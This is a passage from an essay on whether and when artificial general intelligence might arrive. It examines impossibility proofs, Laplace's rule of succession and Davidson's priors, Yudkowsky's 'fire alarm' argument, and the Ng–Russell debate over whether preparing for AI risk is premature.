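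Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. Its mathematics doesn't depend on people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, the collection used in the contest that a neural network won in 2012. The proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which a simple program can calculate.

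A defender might try to repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can follow algorithms that scramble their inputs. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the training data include what they write down, each step may be easy to learn. Leaving those steps out could make the problem impossible, but the difficulty would then come from the choice of data. A repair would also need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods whose biases happen to suit that behaviour.

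Van Rooij has stressed that her proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This rules out some strange cases but still allows strings of nonsense that no person would produce, so it doesn't limit the proof to human behaviour. The claim about real engineers fails for the same reason. Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than they do in some respects, but she may face a harder problem because she must handle distributions that human behaviour never produces.

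Guerzhoy's reply is convincing, but it does not show that AGI is possible. He says he has not proved the opposite claim. Learning human behaviour may still be intractable for a reason nobody has found.

### Other arguments for impossibility

Some people think the existence of human beings settles the matter, since a physical process produced them. In Guerzhoy's version of this argument, if producing organisms with human language is intractable, then either a standard assumption in computer science is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumption than accept that such an event happened.

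The fact that evolution produced intelligence is a fair objection to the idea that no physical process could feasibly do so, but it is much weaker support for today's methods. Evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms, and it did not work by imitating records of human behaviour. A task can also be tractable in the technical sense and still cost more than any company could pay.

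Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that people and their surroundings are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture, partly because these systems are non-ergodic, meaning their past behaviour is not a reliable sample of their future. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, had already objected that their earlier book showed only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques and did not rule out other kinds of theory.

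Another difficulty with Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that people have no exact model of the economy or of one another, yet they manage well enough to count as intelligent. To match them, a machine would need to act about as well under the same uncertainty, and it is unclear why that should require a complete model. They have a stronger case for doubting that success in closed tests will carry over to open-ended situations, but only further tests can show whether it does.

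Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, are about learning. LeCun, for example, calls for world models (internal models of how things behave). A large enough network could probably represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from a feasible amount of data. No current theorem resolves this question for human-level ability.

### Which sense of "knowing how" fits the evidence?

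No one has a plan for building AGI that meets the demanding definitions. No existing system has shown the full range of human abilities, and no scaling law predicts how much computation would produce it. Even a perfectly reliable loss curve would not be a plan, because no one knows how low the loss must be for a machine to be able to run a laboratory for a year. No one can adequately explain why existing systems work, either.

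The evidence supports the claim that the leading companies have a promising method, if that method includes more than scaling. Large networks, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that stores notes have together produced rapid gains on problems that earlier models could hardly attempt. The claim is compatible with the AAAI survey, in which 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to build AGI. The case for scaling alone is weaker, because there was little visible progress on continual learning over the same period.

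The ability to learn a job over months is now the most informative thing to test. If extensions of existing techniques start to produce it, the method will look much closer to sufficient. If systems' scores keep rising but they still have to be retrained to learn anything lasting, Sutskever and the others who expect to need a new idea were probably right.

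## What past failure and an unknown route allow one to conclude

The failure of past predictions and the lack of a known way to build AGI both give some reason to doubt that it is near, but neither justifies confidence that it is decades away. Many people rely on one of these arguments without examining current systems at all. Enthusiasts make much the same mistakes in the opposite direction.

### The argument from past failure

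The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier predictions of general intelligence failed.
2. Present predictions resemble them in the respects that matter.
3. Present predictions will therefore probably fail too.

The best-known dated predictions, by Simon, Good and Minsky, failed because their dates were too early. Their failure suggests at most that today's dates are also too early, and it can't show by how much. Simon gave computers ten years to win at chess, and they took forty. If an executive who expects AGI in three years is wrong by the same factor, AGI will arrive in twelve. Forecasting errors need not scale this way, but a forecast can be badly wrong and still be much closer to the truth than "not this century".

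The claim that present predictions resemble earlier ones is harder to check. Armstrong and Sotala use the term "outside view" for a forecast that groups examples together and assumes they follow the same trend. They cite Ray Kurzweil, who noticed that many measures of computing had grown exponentially, put AI in the same group and concluded that it would grow exponentially too. People who cite the AI winters use the same method but reach the opposite conclusion because they choose a different group of examples.

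The history of flight shows how predictions based on past failure can go wrong. In October 1903 a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. The *New York Times* suggested that it might take one to ten million years to develop a machine that flew. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Every earlier attempt at sustained powered flight had failed, but most of those machines had been nearly impossible to steer, and the Wrights had spent years working on control.

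For AI, it is useful to check whether present forecasts repeat the mistakes that made the early ones fail. A history that Muehlhauser quotes describes young researchers who believed that the essence of great chess playing was also the core of human thought, without having to explain why many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Present forecasts rely on trends across many different tasks, so they don't depend on that mistake.

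Someone who expects AI systems' rising scores on short, checkable tasks to continue into jobs that last for months may be making the error that Dreyfus criticised, taking an early success on a simple task for progress towards general intelligence. A 1982 *Fortune* article called it the "first-step fallacy". The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered arriving at MIT in 1974 and finding AI in "explosive growth". A few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be nothing more than simple demonstrations. Whether the current expectation is also mistaken depends on how the systems do on the longer jobs, which we can't learn from the history.

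### How many failures, and whose?

Even if present forecasts resemble past ones, the strength of the evidence from past failures depends on how many there were. Popular accounts usually count two booms before the present one, but Muehlhauser regards only the first, from 1956 to 1973, as mainly about human-level intelligence.

Counting individual forecasts gives a larger number of failures, but the early forecasters were a small group who influenced one another. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. If they all relied on the same belief about chess, their forecasts are closer to one failure than to several.

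The result also changes if doubters are counted. The mathematician Ed Moore drew a chart of computer scientists, running from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. He placed Claude Shannon "a little left of center", towards the believers, but even Shannon expected a long wait. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The claim that AI researchers always say human-level AI is coming soon is therefore false for much of the field's history.

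Muehlhauser thinks that in the 1960s he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and John Pierce after more than 40. He knows how things turned out, so this is a generous guess. If he is right, though, a careful outsider could have found the weaknesses of the early forecasts by studying the methods, without any record of earlier failures.

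### Laplace's rule of succession

A rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns counts of this kind into probabilities. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far, and asked how confident that person should be about tomorrow. If each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally plausible at the start, then after *s* successes in *n* trials the next one succeeds with probability

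*(s + 1)/(n + 2)*

It is as though two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, had taken place before the real ones.

If each boom counts as a trial, the probability that the next one fails is 2/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two. The dispute over whether the 1980s count changes this probability by only about eight percentage points, and even the higher figure leaves a one in four chance of success. Treating ten failed forecasts as independent trials gives 11/12, or about 92 per cent, but those forecasts may all repeat one opinion.

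Now treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent. The chance of ten more failures is

*71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81*

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 10/81, or about 12 per cent, for AGI within ten years.

These numbers are less solid than they look, because they depend on two choices, the starting date and the assumption that a field with no record has an even chance of success on its first attempt. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is bolder than anything Simon wrote. With months instead of years as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 per cent. After 70 years the choice between months and years hardly matters, but the unreasonably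 optimistic starting assumption still raises the result.

### Davidson's refinement

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy keeps Laplace's basic method but replaces its starting assumption. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly figures on the effort going into AI and the news that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

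Davidson thinks such a person should have begun with a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and his central figure is 1 in 300. Starting at 1 in 300 is like starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Adding 70 real failures lowers the chance for the next year to 1 in 370. The chance within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent.

The choices matter a great deal, as these ten-year figures from 2026 show:

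| First year of the count | Chance assumed for that first year | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.2% |
| 1956 | 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% |
| 2000 | 1/2 (Laplace) | 27% |
| 1956 | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1956 | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

With Davidson's central figure, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. The chance is low almost entirely because of the initial belief that AGI would be hard. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance well below 5 per cent must have another reason, such as a belief that even in 1956 the task would have looked like centuries of work.

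Davidson bases his range partly on how long other ambitious goals in science and engineering took to achieve. He lists 11, with a median completion time of 75 years. AI research has lasted 70 years, so by that standard it is not unusual that it hasn't yet reached its main goal. But his list leaves out goals that people are still pursuing or have abandoned, and he calls all his arguments of this kind fairly weak.

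He also tried counting effort instead of years. The number of researchers and the amount of computation were growing fast, so the years from 2020 to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort made by 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI in that period was 4 per cent when he counted calendar years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' working years and 15 per cent when he counted computation. After weighting these and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

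One commenter on Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, called the whole approach "useless" because research has no clear-cut first trial from which to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of those in his simpler model. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the same starting assumptions should also fit other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading. Anyone who finds the resulting chance of mind-reading machines too high has a reason to doubt the figure for AGI, or to explain why AGI is different.

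The larger limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were still far from AGI. The figures also leave out the rapid gains since then, which are a reason to raise them. His 8 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate, but it needs adjusting for what the technology can do.

### The argument from an unknown route

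The other argument looks like this:

1. No one knows how to build AGI.
2. If no one knows how to build something, it is far off.
3. AGI is therefore far off.

The claim that no one knows how to build AGI is true if it means that nobody has a construction plan, but contestable if it means that nobody has a promising method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even if the claim were true in both senses, people could not infer from it how far away AGI is. To know that AGI is decades away, they would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find, and they are unlikely to know that before the work is nearly complete.

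The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to experiments on how people react to smoke. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing about it. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no event to make concern about AGI acceptable in the same way, because people will always be able to dispute what a new result means.

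He also doubts that people who say AGI is distant have worked out a forecast. At a conference panel where well-known researchers agreed that it was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent, and they reached about 90 per cent in 2019, shortly after the two years had passed.

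The panellist was right, which counts slightly against Yudkowsky's view that such forecasts are hopeless. But a researcher who could forecast results on one narrow test only about two years ahead had little basis for confidence about AGI ten years ahead.

One reader of the essay compared the wait for artificial general intelligence to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year may therefore be reasoning correctly, despite the old joke. But with a 1 in 20 chance each year, 70 failures in a row would happen less than 3 per cent of the time, so someone who had given the same answer since 1956 should have begun to suspect that the yearly chance was lower.

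Yudkowsky goes too far if he means that an unknown route is no evidence at all that AGI is far off. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is less than five years away, and that outsiders could see the route half the time if it were that close and never if it were further off. If they look and see no route, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. Ignorance of the route should therefore lengthen a forecast somewhat. How much depends on how often people recognise a route in advance, and Yudkowsky cites history as evidence that they seldom do.

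### Flight and nuclear fission

He begins with Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. Wright told the story in a speech in France in 1908, joking about his skill at prediction. In 1901 the brothers had just had a disappointing season with a glider whose wings produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of small model wings and learned how to design better ones. The example depends on Wright's memory of a remark from seven years earlier, but it is still a good one, because the person closest to success thought it was half a century away and a few months of measurements changed his prospects.

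Yudkowsky's example of Enrico Fermi is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before building the first nuclear reactor, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The usual source for this is the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, had said ten per cent. That matches Yudkowsky's figure, but Fermi had a route forward. He knew that the question could be settled by measuring how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, and physicists made that measurement within months. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later spoke of "fifty years", but admits that he has no citation for it.

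The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell recall a third case in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The contrast slightly overstates how quickly Rutherford was proved wrong, because Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 used more energy than they released, but wrong to speak as though there could be no others.

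Critics can reply that people remember the sudden successes and forget the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. A commenter on the website MetaFilter objected in 2017 that AI had "the exact opposite problem", because it had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Nuclear fusion has also taken longer than predicted. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it as a source of energy within twenty years, but no fusion power station sells electricity yet.

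Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and that a forecast of "fifty years" is no sign that success is close. He claims that success looks the same to people at the time whether it is close or decades away.

George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799. Someone who said every year from then on that powered flight was more than five years away would have been right in 99 of the next 104 years and wrong in the last five, when a warning would have been most useful. Critics are right that sudden success is rare in any given year, but as Yudkowsky argues, this does not help anyone recognise the year in which it comes.

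### Is it too early to worry?

People often conclude from these arguments that concern about the dangers of AGI is premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version in February 2015. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

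Fortune reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he did not object to other people studying the question but did not want to be on the committee himself. In the later *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for a United States Senate forum, he wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

Ng's comparison implies both that dangerous AI is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Russell answered the first claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) by arguing that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin preparing. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is seriously trying to move billions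 of people there, whereas companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He compares AI development instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought of what people would breathe there.

He is right that distance alone is no reason to wait. Dafoe and Russell had made a similar point to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In Etzioni's survey, 67.5 per cent of researchers put superintelligence more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell was among them, but he and Dafoe replied that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. They quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence had prompted the dispute, as saying that his case did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough.

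But the asteroid comparison does not address Ng's other claim. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what they need to deflect, while nobody in 2015 knew what kind of system AGI would be, so research might have been wasted on the wrong kind. Yudkowsky replied by listing several research programmes that he thought could usefully start immediately. His list shows that some researchers had ideas, but not that the ideas would work. He and Ng disagree mainly about whether useful research could begin before anyone knew what AGI would look like, and a forecast of when it will arrive cannot settle that.

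The alternative is to wait for a sign. Etzioni later proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would warn that human-level AI is coming. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that this works only if the warning comes early enough to prepare. If preparation takes fifteen years, a warning five years ahead comes ten years too late. If Yudkowsky is right, people will also be arguing about whether the warning has come.

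"Premature" is a much stronger claim than "probably far off". To justify doing nothing, the chance of AGI arriving before people could prepare would have to be negligible, or the available work worthless. Even Davidson's method, which used no information about what AI systems could do, gave about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. That figure doesn't measure how dangerous AGI would be or determine how much anyone should spend on preparing for it, but people routinely insure against less likely events.

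### The opposite mistake

Doubts about the pessimists' arguments don't show that AGI is imminent. Developers' confidence is weak evidence that it is, since the pioneers of the 1960s were also confident, with much less money at stake.

Impressive results can also mislead people about how close artificial general intelligence is because, as Yudkowsky points out, the first remarkable things computers do will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that a machine could win at chess without methods that generalise easily. AlphaGo seemed more significant to him because it relied on fairly general techniques. A new success is only evidence that artificial general intelligence is near to the extent that the method behind it would also work on other problems.

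Others point to the sceptics' record. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) opens its discussion of a book by Russell with science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. The reviewer is only half joking. But the law doesn't cover timing, which is what Simon got wrong about chess.

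Russell uses Rutherford's "moonshine" remark similarly, as a warning against betting on human failure. The example is a fair reply to anyone who calls AGI impossible without giving a reason, but it is not evidence that AGI is near. It also leaves out the sceptics who were right, such as the physicists who rejected perpetual motion and Dreyfus, who criticised the symbolic programs of his day.

Laplace's rule shows why neither side can rely on its opponents' record alone. Suppose an optimist says AGI will arrive by 2030 and a sceptic says it will not. Two earlier booms ended without AGI, so the rule gives the optimist a 3/4 chance of being wrong. Piet Hut and Rémi Coulom both expected computers to take longer to win at Go than they did, so the rule gives the sceptic the same chance of being wrong. Exactly one of them will be wrong, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum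 is 1.5. To choose between the two records, one has to ask why each earlier forecast failed and whether the same reason applies now.
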